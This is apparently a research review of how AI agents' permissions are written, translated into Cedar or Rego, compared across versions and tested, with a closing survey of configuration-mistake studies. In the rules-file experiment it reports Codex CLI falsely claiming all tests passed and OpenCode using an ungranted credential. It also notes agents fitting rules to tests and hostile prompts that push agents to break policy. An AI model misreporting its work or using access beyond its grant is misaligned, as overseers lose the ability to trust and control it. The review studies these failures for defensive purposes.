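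The policy partly caused some of the mistakes. One line in the file requires the model to block test credentials that follow a real format, while another requires it to allow values that are obviously synthetic. Five of the 17 false alarms involved realistic made-up values in clearly labeled test data, where a careful person could defend either answer. The paper describes the format as one that people without programming skills can edit, and its authors' own revisions took about 15 minutes, but they have not yet studied how security staff use it.

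A model may apply a policy better when someone has already organized the relevant facts. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways to decide whether an agent may use a tool: formal logic rules, a hand-written program with risk scores, and a model that reads policy instructions. All three received the same structured facts about each tool and task, and each judged all 20 scenarios correctly. These results can't show which method is best, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in establishing the facts, such as whether a tool sends data over the network.

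### The same text with a different model

Park and colleagues ran the identical policy file on four models:

| Model reading the policy | Sensitive prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4 to 96.5% for four models, which omits the lowest score. If a company replaced the best of these models with the worst, the number of missed prompts would rise from 13 to about 132, but a reviewer who watched only the policy file would see no change.

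OpenAI's own tests show a smaller spread. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six of the company's models on 596 prompts covering the Spec's text-only sections. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, so a newer model does not necessarily follow the text more closely. Part of the spread arises because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the current text. The prompts were simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the models.

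Guo and Wolfe used another model to grade the answers. Its grading became more accurate when they added a short note to each prompt explaining what compliance would mean in that case, although they write that the Spec should, in theory, be all the grader needs.

A Cedar rule returns the same decision whichever model made the request. A team that writes its policy in plain language can get some of that stability by recording the model's exact version next to the policy, so that a change to either appears in a diff. It would also need to rerun its tests whenever the model changes, as it would after editing a rule.

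### One rules file and four coding agents

The agent reads context files such as AGENTS.md, but usually no second model enforces them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the independent researcher Dhuri (2026) tested what one such file does. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the run, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

The file had 278 words, with rules on matters such as handling money and storing passwords. Four agents worked on small programs that Dhuri had built: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code did 20 programs and the others mostly 12. Each agent did the work three times, once with no file, once with the rules file, and once with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the harnesses' permission prompts to isolate the effect of the text, and scored the programs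 with tests that the agents couldn't see:

| Agent | Tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score because two rules conflicted. The first applied to any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. It required the program to demand a unique key with each request, so that a repeated request would take effect only once. The second required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't mention keys. Codex CLI demanded keys anyway, in parts of the programs that the tasks had not singled out, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. The other three agents followed the second rule.

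Dhuri had not planned the clash, and concedes that Codex CLI's reading is defensible, because another line told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, so an employee who read only its report would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

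So the fall in the score came from an agent that followed its instructions. In Cedar, a forbid rule overrides a permit rule, so an author knows which will apply. English has no such convention, and four agents resolved the same conflict in two ways. The finding rests on only one agent, which did each program once per condition, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own view of what the tasks meant. The statistical range for the fall is wide, from 11 to 53 percentage points.

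*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a larger evaluation by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, had similar results. It found that context files did not improve task success across several agents and models, and raised costs by more than 20%. The agents tended to follow the files, and Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. They advise including only minimal requirements. A company that adds a sentence to its context file after every incident would be going against this advice.

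Dhuri's experiment couldn't show a benefit from the file either, because the agents made none of the kinds of mistakes that the automated checkers looked for, with or without it. The checkers flagged 31 possible bugs. Dhuri reviewed each one without knowing which version of the experiment it came from, and found that all were false alarms.

The experiment also shows how a model can change unnoticed. Dhuri had planned to test Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol but left out the setting that selects a model, so the tool ran its default, GPT-6.1 Sol. The switch appeared only in the tool's session logs. Gemini CLI's records listed two different models within single steps.

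Three of the agents also did tasks that might lead them to cross a boundary. A gate, a simple filter with no model in it, sat between the agents and a mock service to block forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all the attempts, and the gate blocked every one.

These counts provide almost no evidence about whether the file helped. Dhuri meant to run the agents both with and without the gate, but because of an error in the script, the gate was always on, both for agents with the rules file and for those with no file. We therefore don't know how often they would have succeeded in crossing with only the text to restrain them. A secondary count suggests the file may have had some effect. In all 5 runs without the file, OpenCode used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. With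 a file that forbade this, it tried in one run of 5, and the gate stopped it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything.

Dhuri points out that the gate had an advantage companies may lack, because the author knew every boundary in advance and could list the forbidden requests. The gate could not have handled the flood at the warehouse.

### Translating prose into rules

A company might hope to get both benefits by writing its policy in English and having a model translate it into Cedar or Rego. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a system that does this. All three work at Sondera, a company that publishes its own software for enforcing such policies on agents. The translation runs as a loop:

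1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
2. A model, called the generator, drafts Cedar rules from the policy text, the agent's instructions and the schema.
3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, fields that the schema lacks, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. The paper calls this the hard critic.
4. A second model, the soft critic, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text.
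5. The generator revises the draft in response to both critics, until the rules are good enough.

The hard critic is reliable, but it can't check whether a rule matches what the company intended. Like Cedar's schema check, it would accept a limit of $5,000 where the text had $500. Only the soft critic could catch that mistake, and it is a language model with the same weaknesses as any other model that reads prose.

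Mondl and colleagues tested the loop on the medical-records policy from Hong and colleagues' study. By their count, the policy has 88 rules (Hong and colleagues counted 57), and the earlier study had hand-written checks for 23 of the 88. They passed each tool call from recordings of earlier runs to the Cedar engine to see what it would have blocked, and did not run any agents themselves.

The translated policy clearly covered more. Even in ordinary runs where the hand-written checks had been active, Cedar blocked 167 of 300. But the results look different for the runs in which an agent tried to write something to a patient's record:

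| Agent's tools in the recording | Ordinary runs with a write: blocked | Hostile runs with a write: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Purpose-built tools with hand-written checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The hostile runs used prompts meant to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. Cedar blocked nearly every run with a write in both groups. A rule that forbade all writes would have scored 100% in every row, so the block rate can't show that the rules distinguish dangerous requests from routine ones.

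In the paper's totals for purpose-built tools, Cedar blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs, and only 79 of the blocked runs included a write. It must therefore have blocked 94 of the 216 runs without a write, which contradicts the paper's description of such runs as impossible to block.

Some of the rules behind these refusals are sensible. The two that blocked calls most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with before a write, and to get confirmation. A working agent might have responded to the refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, as the agents in Hong and colleagues' live tests could, but these calls were recorded, so no agent could respond. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether an agent could still do its job, and they warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way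 too often. Some of the rules also came from the program code of Hong and colleagues' tools, which a third model had copied, rather than from the prose.

In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) of Apple tried a similar translation into Rego. A model splits each sentence into parts, such as who may do what to which resource, under what condition and for what purpose. A sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but forbids changing them becomes two statements. The system turns the parts into Rego, checks that the result compiles, and tests it.

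The system started with 485 statements about access and discarded 96 as too ambiguous or not really policies. Of the remaining 389, 371 produced Rego that compiled, or 95.3%. The authors then tested each of the 371 with one request that it should allow and one that it should deny:

| Result | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted statements that compiled | 371 of 389 | 95.3% |
| Compiled rules that allowed what they should | 305 of 371 | 82.2% |
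| Compiled rules that denied what they should | 367 of 371 | 98.9% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the generated rules deny by default, and a file that denied every request would pass all of these tests. The 82.2% is more informative, though Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failures mainly to badly generated tests. When they used a simpler, rule-based test generator, only 62.1% passed.

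A bigger problem is that the system generated the rules and their tests from the same extracted parts. If it extracted "under $500" as "under $5,000", the rule and its test would share the mistake, and the test would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to separate the two steps, perhaps by involving a person. A company would also want to know which 96 sentences never became rules, since employees might still believe that the engine enforced them.

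Companies can already buy such a translator as part of AgentCore. After the schema check, AWS uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive, or impossible to satisfy. This step can catch a rule that would allow every refund, or none. It is less likely to catch a small difference between two reasonable limits, such as the mismatch over a refund of exactly $500 in AWS's example.

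### Who wrote a translated rule?

Under the shop's policy, the agent may refund up to $100 without asking anyone. A customer bought two lamps for $90 each in one order, and both arrived broken. A translator could compare each refund with $100 and allow both. It could instead add up the refunds on the order, reach $180, and send the second one to an employee. Both versions fit the policy's wording, so whoever chooses between them decides how much of the shop's money the agent may refund without asking.

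Legal scholars have run into the same problem. Some expect clear, definite laws to translate easily into code, and few laws seem more definite than a speed limit. Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson tested this in an experiment, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that they asked 52 programmers to automate speed-limit enforcement, and that a sensor in a car recorded its speed over an hour-long commute.

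The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offense or a whole stretch of speeding was one, according to the paper as quoted in Slashdot's *Speeding Ticket Robots*. If a sensor took a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding would bring 600 tickets under the first interpretation and one under the second. A police officer rarely has to consider the question, because an officer stops a car once. Hartzog, a law professor, said that turning even a simple law into code was "significantly more complicated than one thought", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you’ll really hate speeding ticket robots*.

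A programmer who notices such a gap can ask the person who wrote the rule, but a model may fill it without telling anyone, and may fill it differently next time. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn that repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different Rego. If a team keeps only the English in its repository and regenerates the rules for each release, its refund limit could change even though nobody edited the text. The team should therefore version and review the generated rules too.

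Mondl and colleagues partly answer the question of authorship by labeling each Cedar rule with its source, so a reader can trace the rule about confirming writes to section 5.1 of the policy text. But a model, GPT-5.2, had drafted that text for Hong and colleagues, who expanded it with a method for analyzing hazards. Gemini 3 Pro then translated it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the translation. Prose policies written for models can have mixed authorship too. Anthropic, for example, names several Claude models among the contributors to its constitution.

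In some systems, nobody writes the rules in prose first. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver then searches for any situation in which the draft would break a set of safety requirements, and the model revises the draft until the solver finds none. Administrators then review and confirm the rules. The solver's proof covers only the requirements that people thought to include. If nobody listed a ceiling on refunds, for example, the solver would not flag a draft that lacked one.

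Accountability in Bovens's sense requires the person who approves a translated rule to answer for it, since the model can't. That is fair only if the person understood what they approved. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because they believe people without technical training can read it and check the output, but they did not test this. The faulty sample files in Microsoft's manual suggest that even people who write Rego professionally can misjudge it.

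The shop could ask the manager to approve decisions as well as code. It could run the translation several times, or have several people translate the sentence, and look for requests that the versions handle differently, such as the refunds for the two lamps. The manager would decide whether the second refund needs an employee's approval, and the team would store the answer in the repository as a test that every later translation must pass. If an auditor asked about the $180 six months later, the manager could explain the decision without reading Cedar.

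## What does a comparison of two policy versions show, and what does it miss?

An employee at the shop edits the Cedar rule against refunding orders more than 30 days old, and titles the pull request "Stricter check on old orders". The text diff shows one changed line:

```
  when {
-   context.orderAgeDays > 30
+   context.orderAgeDays > 30 && context.amount > 100
  };
```

The new line adds a second condition to a forbid rule, so the rule now blocks fewer requests. Before the edit, the engine refused an $80 refund on a 45-day-old order. Now it allows that refund, because the ban no longer covers amounts of $100 or less. In a permit rule, the same extra condition would have removed permissions. The word `forbid` is six lines above the edit, so a reviewer could easily overlook it and think the edit makes the policy stricter.

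Unlike a text diff, a semantic diff compares which requests two versions allow, and so it can reveal that this edit loosened the policy.

### Comparing sets of requests

Let Allow(P) be the set of all requests that policy P permits. A request belongs to Allow(old) if the order is the tenant's own, the amount is under $500, and the order is at most 30 days old. Allow(new) weakens the third condition, requiring only that the order is at most 30 days old or the amount is at most $100.

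Two questions determine how the sets relate:

| Outcome | Does the new version allow anything the old one denied? | Does it deny anything the old one allowed? | Relation between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | No | No | They are identical |
| More permissive | Yes | No | Allow(new) contains all of Allow(old), and more |
| Less permissive | No | Yes | Allow(old) contains all of Allow(new), and more |
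| Incomparable | Yes | Yes | Neither contains the other |

No program could try every combination of amount and age, so the comparison turns each version into a formula. Let t mean that the order is the tenant's own, a the amount, and d the order's age in days:

```
old:  t and a < 500 and not (d > 30)
new:  t and a < 500 and not (d > 30 and a > 100)
```

To answer the first question, a solver looks for values that make "new" true and "old" false. For "new" to be true, t must be true and a must be under 500. "Old" has the same two conditions, so it can be false only if d is over 30. The new ban must also not apply, which limits a to 100 or less. The solver returns any request that meets these conditions, such as $80 and 45 days, as a counterexample to the claim that the new version allows nothing the old one denied.

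For the second question, the solver looks for values that make "old" true and "new" false. "Old" requires d to be at most 30, but then the new ban can't apply, so "new" is also true. The solver can prove that no such values exist, so the new version is more permissive.

The solver may pick a strange counterexample, such as a refund of −$5. The policy sets a maximum amount but no minimum, so the shop would learn of a gap that was there before the edit. A single counterexample proves that the two versions differ, but it doesn't show how much. The solver could return a $1 refund on a 31-day-old order, which a reviewer might dismiss, even though the same edit allows a $100 refund on a ten-year-old order.

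Now suppose the employee also lowers the limit in the permit rule from $500 to $300:

| Request | Original policy | After the first edit | After both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, order 12 days old | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $80, order 45 days old | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| $400, order 12 days old | Allow | Allow | Deny |

The final version allows something the original denied and denies something the original allowed, so the two are incomparable. The result depends on which version the team compares against. If the employee makes the edits in separate pull requests, comparing the second with the version just before it gives "less permissive" and doesn't show that the first edit loosened the policy.

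None of the four outcomes shows whether a change is right or wrong. The support manager may well want to allow small refunds on old orders. A less permissive version can do harm, because customers with a valid claim for $400 will now be refused.

### From Margrave to AWS's policy checks

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes this kind of comparison and a tool built for it, Margrave. In the paper's imagined example, a company finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. A comparison needs only the two versions of the policy, so it can help even if the company has never written down precise requirements.

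One demonstration of Margrave used a university's rules for grades. Teaching assistants were supposed to handle internal grades, while faculty were responsible for external ones. A careless edit gave assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave compared the policy before and after the edit and listed eight newly permitted combinations of role, action and grade, four of which involved external grades. Someone who knew how the university worked could spot the mistake in that list without having written a rule against it.

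Margrave represents a policy as a diagram of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a student, with a decision at the end of each path. To compare two versions, it combines their diagrams and labels each path with both decisions. Its output covers every difference, rather than giving a single counterexample. Margrave took two milliseconds to compare two versions of the rules for a real conference management program, which needed 50 such questions. But yes-or-no questions suit roles better than amounts of money, and Fisler and colleagues warned that representing such data directly would make the diagrams enormous.

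Later tools used solvers that can reason about numbers and text. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presented Zelkova, which translates AWS access policies into formulas. Zelkova checks whether one policy allows everything that another allows, and running the check in both directions gives the four outcomes.

In one example, a policy let everyone read the files of a university course, except that students could not read the exam answers. Strangers on the internet could read the answers, because "everyone" included them. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if it can't translate part of a policy or the solver runs out of time. In 2018 it gave users only the outcome, though its developers planned to add example requests.

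AWS began offering such comparisons for customers' reviews in November 2023. Its *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a setup in which the check runs on every pull request and posts a comment if the new version grants too much access. In one example, the old policy lets employees start and stop only the servers labeled with their own names. The new version drops that condition, and the check fails.

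A team can compare a change with the previous version or with a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions anyone may grant. With a fixed reference, a series of small increases can't add up to more than the security team accepted at the start. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams can automatically approve policies that conform to their standards and review the rest more closely. If the shop automatically approved every change that grants nothing new, a person would review the edit to the ban, but a separate pull request to lower the limit to $300 would be approved automatically, and the shop might first learn about it from customers.

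### Cedar Analysis and SymCert

AWS released a similar tool for Cedar in 2025. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* tests it on a photo-sharing application, where one rule lets people view and comment on their own photos and on public image files. A developer splits the rule into three shorter ones that seem to do the same thing, the last of which forbids access to private files. The comparison returns "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting, because the ban also locks owners out of their own private photos. The developer then replaces the ban with an exception inside the rule on image files, and the result changes to "equivalent".

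The program that compares two policy versions may wrongly report them as "equivalent" if it translates some part of Cedar into the wrong formula. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for building such analyses and proving them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

The proofs cover two properties, soundness and completeness. An analysis is sound if no difference exists whenever it reports none. It is complete if every counterexample it returns is real. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete, so it could raise false alarms.

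Completeness was the harder property to prove because a solver may return impossible data. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver's answer includes a category of courses that contains itself. SymCert repairs such an answer into a finite set of data that could exist. Torlak proved that the policies give the same results on the repaired data as on the solver's original answer.

The framework took 158 hours to write and another 505 to prove correct. Modeling and proving five analyses with it took one working day. These analyses include a check for equivalence and the one-way check that gives the four outcomes when run in both directions. A demonstration tool took less than 60 milliseconds on a typical question and flagged possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

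These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The solver is correct. The proofs cover the formulas that SymCert gives it, but not the solver's own code.
- The rules pass Cedar's schema check, and the requests and data match the schema.
- Every person, group or object that the rules or the request mention exists in the data, and no group contains itself, even indirectly.

AWS's production service is also a separate program, written in Rust. Engineers test it daily against the proved version on random inputs, which gives strong evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

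The assumption about the schema matters for the refund policy. Suppose the shop guards against missing order ages by deleting the ban and requiring an age of 30 days or less in the permit rule. The two versions give the same answer for every request that includes an age, so the comparison returns "equivalent". But when the age is missing, the old version allows the refund and the new one denies it, so a reviewer would be wrong to take "equivalent" to mean that the edit did nothing.

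The result also applies only to the current rules. Suppose the shop later adds a permit rule that lets supervisors refund any order. The old ban would have stopped them from refunding a 45-day-old order, but the new version would allow it.

Google released a comparable tool in August 2026 for the Common Expression Language, a small language for writing conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a rule that allows connections on two ports, 80 and 443, only in production. An AI agent shortens the rule and leaves out the parentheses, which opens port 443 everywhere, and the tool returns a connection on port 443 outside production as a counterexample. The tool returns "inconclusive" if a possible problem depends on a function it can't translate. It also checks deeply nested data only down to a depth the user sets, so Google's promise of certainty across all inputs has limits.

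### Why Rego relies more on tests

Because Rego derives from Datalog, no tool can settle every comparison between two Rego policies. Fisler and colleagues warned in 2005 that comparing policies written as full logic programs might be as hard as comparing two ordinary programs. Someone could translate the shop's Rego policy into a formula because it contains only simple conditions, but that would not work for every Rego policy.

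Rego teams therefore rely more on tests, which are sample requests with expected answers. Suppose the shop has three tests: allow $80 at 12 days, deny $650 at 12 days, and deny $80 at 45 days. The last test catches the first edit because it fails when someone narrows the ban. But all three pass with the limit at $300, because none uses an amount between $300 and $499.

*Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* (Martin and Xie, 2007) notes that handwritten tests are tedious to produce and often miss some of a policy's behavior, and proposes using change-impact analysis to generate tests. A team can also run real requests from its decision log through both policy versions and list those with different answers. This shows how the change would have affected past customers, but it can't reveal a new permission that nobody has tried to use.

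Tests have another weakness when an AI agent writes the policy. Google warns that the agent may fit its rules to the existing tests, and that those rules may then fail badly on other requests.

### What can change while the file stays the same

If nobody edits the policy, every comparison of its versions will return "equivalent". The agent's effective permissions can still change.

A comparison of two policy versions doesn't show changes in group membership, which can also change who has access. Cedar's rules often refer to a group, while the application keeps the list of members in its data. In the to-do application that Cutler and colleagues describe, a rule lets a list's readers see it. When the owner shares a list with the interns, the application adds their team to the group of readers, and every intern can then open the list. Two versions are "equivalent" if they give the same answers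 for the same membership, so access can still change when the membership does. If the shop's rules let a group of employees approve large refunds, adding someone to that group expands access as much as an edit to the rules would.

A tool's behavior can also change. Suppose an update to the payment service adds the cost of return shipping to each refund. The engine approves $490, but the customer receives $515.

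The data that reaches the engine can change too. If the warehouse's software starts counting an order's age from delivery instead of purchase, the engine may receive a 45-day-old order as 28 days old and correctly apply the rule to that wrong number.

Finally, the company may replace the model. The engine will give the same answers to the same requests, but the new model may make different requests. Suppose the old model usually offered $20 for a scratched kettle, and the new one refunds the full $80. The shop now pays about four times as much for each scratched kettle, though every refund is well under the limit. If the policy is written in prose, the new model may also interpret the limit differently.

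### Finding changes in the logs

In *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (2019), Xiang, Wu and colleagues argued that tracking configuration files can't fully show who has access. In a large system, the web server, the application and the database may each make part of the decision, and some changes happen without an administrator's knowledge. Their tool, P-DIFF, instead reads access logs, which record who asked for what and whether the system allowed it.

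P-DIFF infers the rules from those records as a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in "allow" or "deny". Ordinary methods for building such trees assume that the right answers never change, but P-DIFF lets each answer vary over time, so a rule can be "anyone may open this folder until May 1, and nobody after that". When an answer changes, the tool alerts an administrator, who decides whether someone intended the change. After a security incident, P-DIFF can also search backward for the change that allowed the harmful access.

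On data from five real systems, P-DIFF detected 86 to 100% of the rule changes, and on average 89% of the changes it reported were real. It found the change responsible for a given access in 85 to 98% of cases.

Alerts like these could be valuable because users complain when a system denies them access, but seldom when it allows too much. Xiang and colleagues cite an analysis of how administrators resolved complaints about denied access, in which 38.1% of the changes granted too much access.

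For the shop, a tool of this kind could detect that a new employee had begun to approve large refunds, but only after the first such refund, and only if the log recorded who approved it. The tool would probably miss the added shipping costs and the miscounted order ages, because the resulting log entries would look normal. The log would contain an allowed refund of $490 in the first case and an allowed refund on a 28-day-old order in the second.

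### Testing how the agent behaves

The shop has to run a new model to learn what it does under an old policy. In a behavioral regression test, a team runs the agent on a fixed set of cases before and after a change and looks for anything that used to work and no longer does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends using a compact set of important tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt or the method for finding documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. The tests check whether an answer breaks a constraint, so the refund agent may phrase a refusal in a new way as long as it still refuses the $650.

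*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) shows why a new model needs new tests. In a small, manual study, several versions of Claude, all now old, attempted the same programming tasks. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its results in extra data. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but a model's answers also vary by chance, and a single repeat can't distinguish between the two explanations.

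Edits to a prompt can also have side effects. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) treats interference between the modules of an agent's prompt as a problem to test for. For example, a new paragraph about delivery times might change how the agent handles refunds, so the team should rerun the tests for all existing modules whenever it adds a module. None of the systems the paper surveyed ran such tests.

The results are harder to interpret than those for ordinary software, where one failed test usually means that something broke. *CASPER* (2026) draws on a case study by Ma and colleagues, who argued that a single failure is too little evidence when a model's answers vary, and that an average over all cases is too coarse. They recommended looking at groups of closely related cases, such as all conversations about late parcels. *AgentAssay* (2026) counts a decline as a regression only if it is statistically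 significant.

An average score can also stay the same while the agent's behavior changes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore tracks which individual cases a new prompt fixes and which it breaks. If an edit fixes ten conversations about delivery and breaks ten about refunds, the total score is unchanged even though the agent now handles refunds worse.

An agent can pass every test and still fail in use. Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations, and the agent never promises a refund above the limit. An agent that made such a promise in 1% of conversations would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The shop can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but at 10,000 conversations a month, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 improper promises. The estimate also holds only for conversations like those in the test, and a customer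 who wants to trick the agent will try things the test didn't include.

*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) measured how well such tests carry over to new cases, using agents that rewrite their own stored skills. The tests were based on verified earlier results. After updates, the agents passed 96.1% of the tests used during the work and 90.3% of hidden ones, which included reworded requests. A simpler method that compared exact outputs reached 71.0% on the hidden tests. In a separate trial with 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless or helpful ones, the tests missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly reversed 8% of the others.

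Tests based on past behavior can preserve past mistakes. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct, the tests blocked 31% of the correct fixes. A procedure for retiring outdated expectations cut that to 8%, with only a slight increase in missed regressions. The shop could make the same mistake if it built its tests from the weeks after the warehouse flood. It would record every refusal to refund a late, cracked kettle as correct, and a new prompt that refunded those customers would fail the tests.

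## Did infrastructure as code reduce configuration mistakes?

Engineers have kept server settings in versioned files for more than a decade, and researchers have scanned hundreds of thousands of those files. The studies show that mistakes are common and often go unfixed for a long time. They don't show whether engineers made more or fewer mistakes when they set up servers by hand, which is what a company would most like to know before managing agent permissions the same way.

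### Counting suspicious patterns

*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) looked for "security smells" in scripts for two server configuration tools. These smells are recurring code patterns that suggest a weakness and need a closer look. Typical examples are a password written in the script, an empty password, or a download with no check for tampering.

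Researchers read 1,956 scripts by hand to list smells, then built a scanner that searches files for these patterns without running them. The scanner reported 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts from 813 open-source repositories, and 7,849 of those smells were hard-coded passwords. An earlier study by the same group found 21,201 smells in 15,232 Puppet scripts.

Rahman and colleagues reported 1,000 randomly chosen smells to the scripts' maintainers, who answered 94 of the reports and agreed with 65 of those. In the Puppet study, maintainers had agreed with 148 of the 212 reports they answered. Both rates are about 70%, but the rate for all reports could be much lower, because maintainers who didn't reply may have thought the reports were worthless.

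Not every smell is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. An attacker can use a payment database password stored in one of the shop's files only if they can read the file, the password still works, and they can reach the database. The scanner checks none of this, so it flags a made-up password in a practice script just as it flags a live one. One of the smells in the Puppet study is a comment containing a word such as "TODO". But a rule that allows refunds up to $5,000 instead of $500 matches no smell, although any customer who talks to the agent could take advantage of it.

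### How often the scanners were wrong

The Puppet scanner's creators reported that 99% of its alerts were right. A later test by Bhuiyan and Rahman put the figure as low as 72% and found 1,560 false alarms in 2,764 scripts, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management* (2022). Many of the false alarms occurred because the scanner misinterpreted Puppet code. When a line used a function to fetch a password, the scanner flagged it as if the password were written in the file. It also treated `undef`, which means "no value" in Puppet, as an actual password.

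Saavedra and Ferreira (2022) retested the Puppet scanner and the Ansible and Chef scanner in *GLITCH*. For each tool, three people separately labeled the smells in about 80 scripts, and a smell counted if at least two people marked it. In the table, precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of the labeled smells it found.

| Scripts for | Precision | Recall |
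|---|---|---|
| Ansible | 67% | 79% |
| Chef | 49% | 60% |
| Puppet | 60% | 72% |

At these rates, about 12,700 of the 21,201 Puppet alerts would be correct, and the scanner would have missed roughly 5,000 other smells, for a true total near 17,700. The estimate is rough, partly because Saavedra and Ferreira chose Puppet scripts to include rare kinds of smell. But it suggests that the original total was about right, even though many of the alerts were wrong. The alerts are therefore more useful for estimating how common smells are than for finding and fixing them.

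Only 32% of the scanner's alerts for hard-coded secrets in Ansible scripts were correct. That category also includes user names and keys, so we can't simply apply the 32% rate to the count of 7,849 hard-coded passwords.

The people who labeled the scripts also often disagreed about what counted as a smell. Depending on the tool, all three gave the same label to only 13 to 20% of the lines that at least one of them had marked.

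### Which mistakes get fixed

More recent studies cover Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs applications across many machines. Engineers write text files that describe each application, including how much memory it needs and what it may access, and Kubernetes sets up the application from those files.

*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) tested whether misconfigurations disappear as a project matures. The study compared the trial and stable versions of 73 projects from a public collection of Helm charts, which are reusable sets of Kubernetes files. Three scanners found 336 misconfigurations in the trial versions. In the stable versions, 72 of these (21%) were gone but 21 new ones had appeared, so the total fell by only 15%, to 285.

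Developers fixed some kinds far more often than others:

| Kind of misconfiguration | Share fixed by the stable version |
|---|---|
| Resource limits and health checks | 55% |
| File system | 43% |
| Software images and network security | 24% |
| Encryption and permission management | 17% |
| Access and privileges | 16% |

Ghorab and colleagues conclude that developers put stability ahead of security, but a simpler explanation may be that stability problems are easier to notice. An application without a memory limit can slow down everything else on its machine, while one with too many privileges still works normally, so nobody has a reason to open its configuration file. Xiang and colleagues made the same point about access rules.

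The low rates don't prove neglect. Ghorab and colleagues counted a misconfiguration as fixed when the scanners stopped reporting it, so the unfixed ones include any false alarms and any settings developers chose deliberately. They also left out projects whose architecture had changed between versions, and developers may fix the most during a redesign. The paper doesn't date the charts, so they may reflect older habits.

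Most problems that such scanners find are minor. In a separate set of 10,000 Kubernetes files from GitHub, the same three scanners rated 60% of misconfigurations low in severity, 38% medium and 1.5% high. The files that define roles and accounts, which determine who may do what, were the worst group, with more than half of their misconfigurations rated medium or high.

Zhang, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes*, avoided false alarms by starting from mistakes that had already caused trouble. They searched the history of 185 open-source repositories for configuration errors that developers had repaired, and counted only those where somebody had described what went wrong. They found 719, of which 533 led to a crash, an outage or an incorrect operation.

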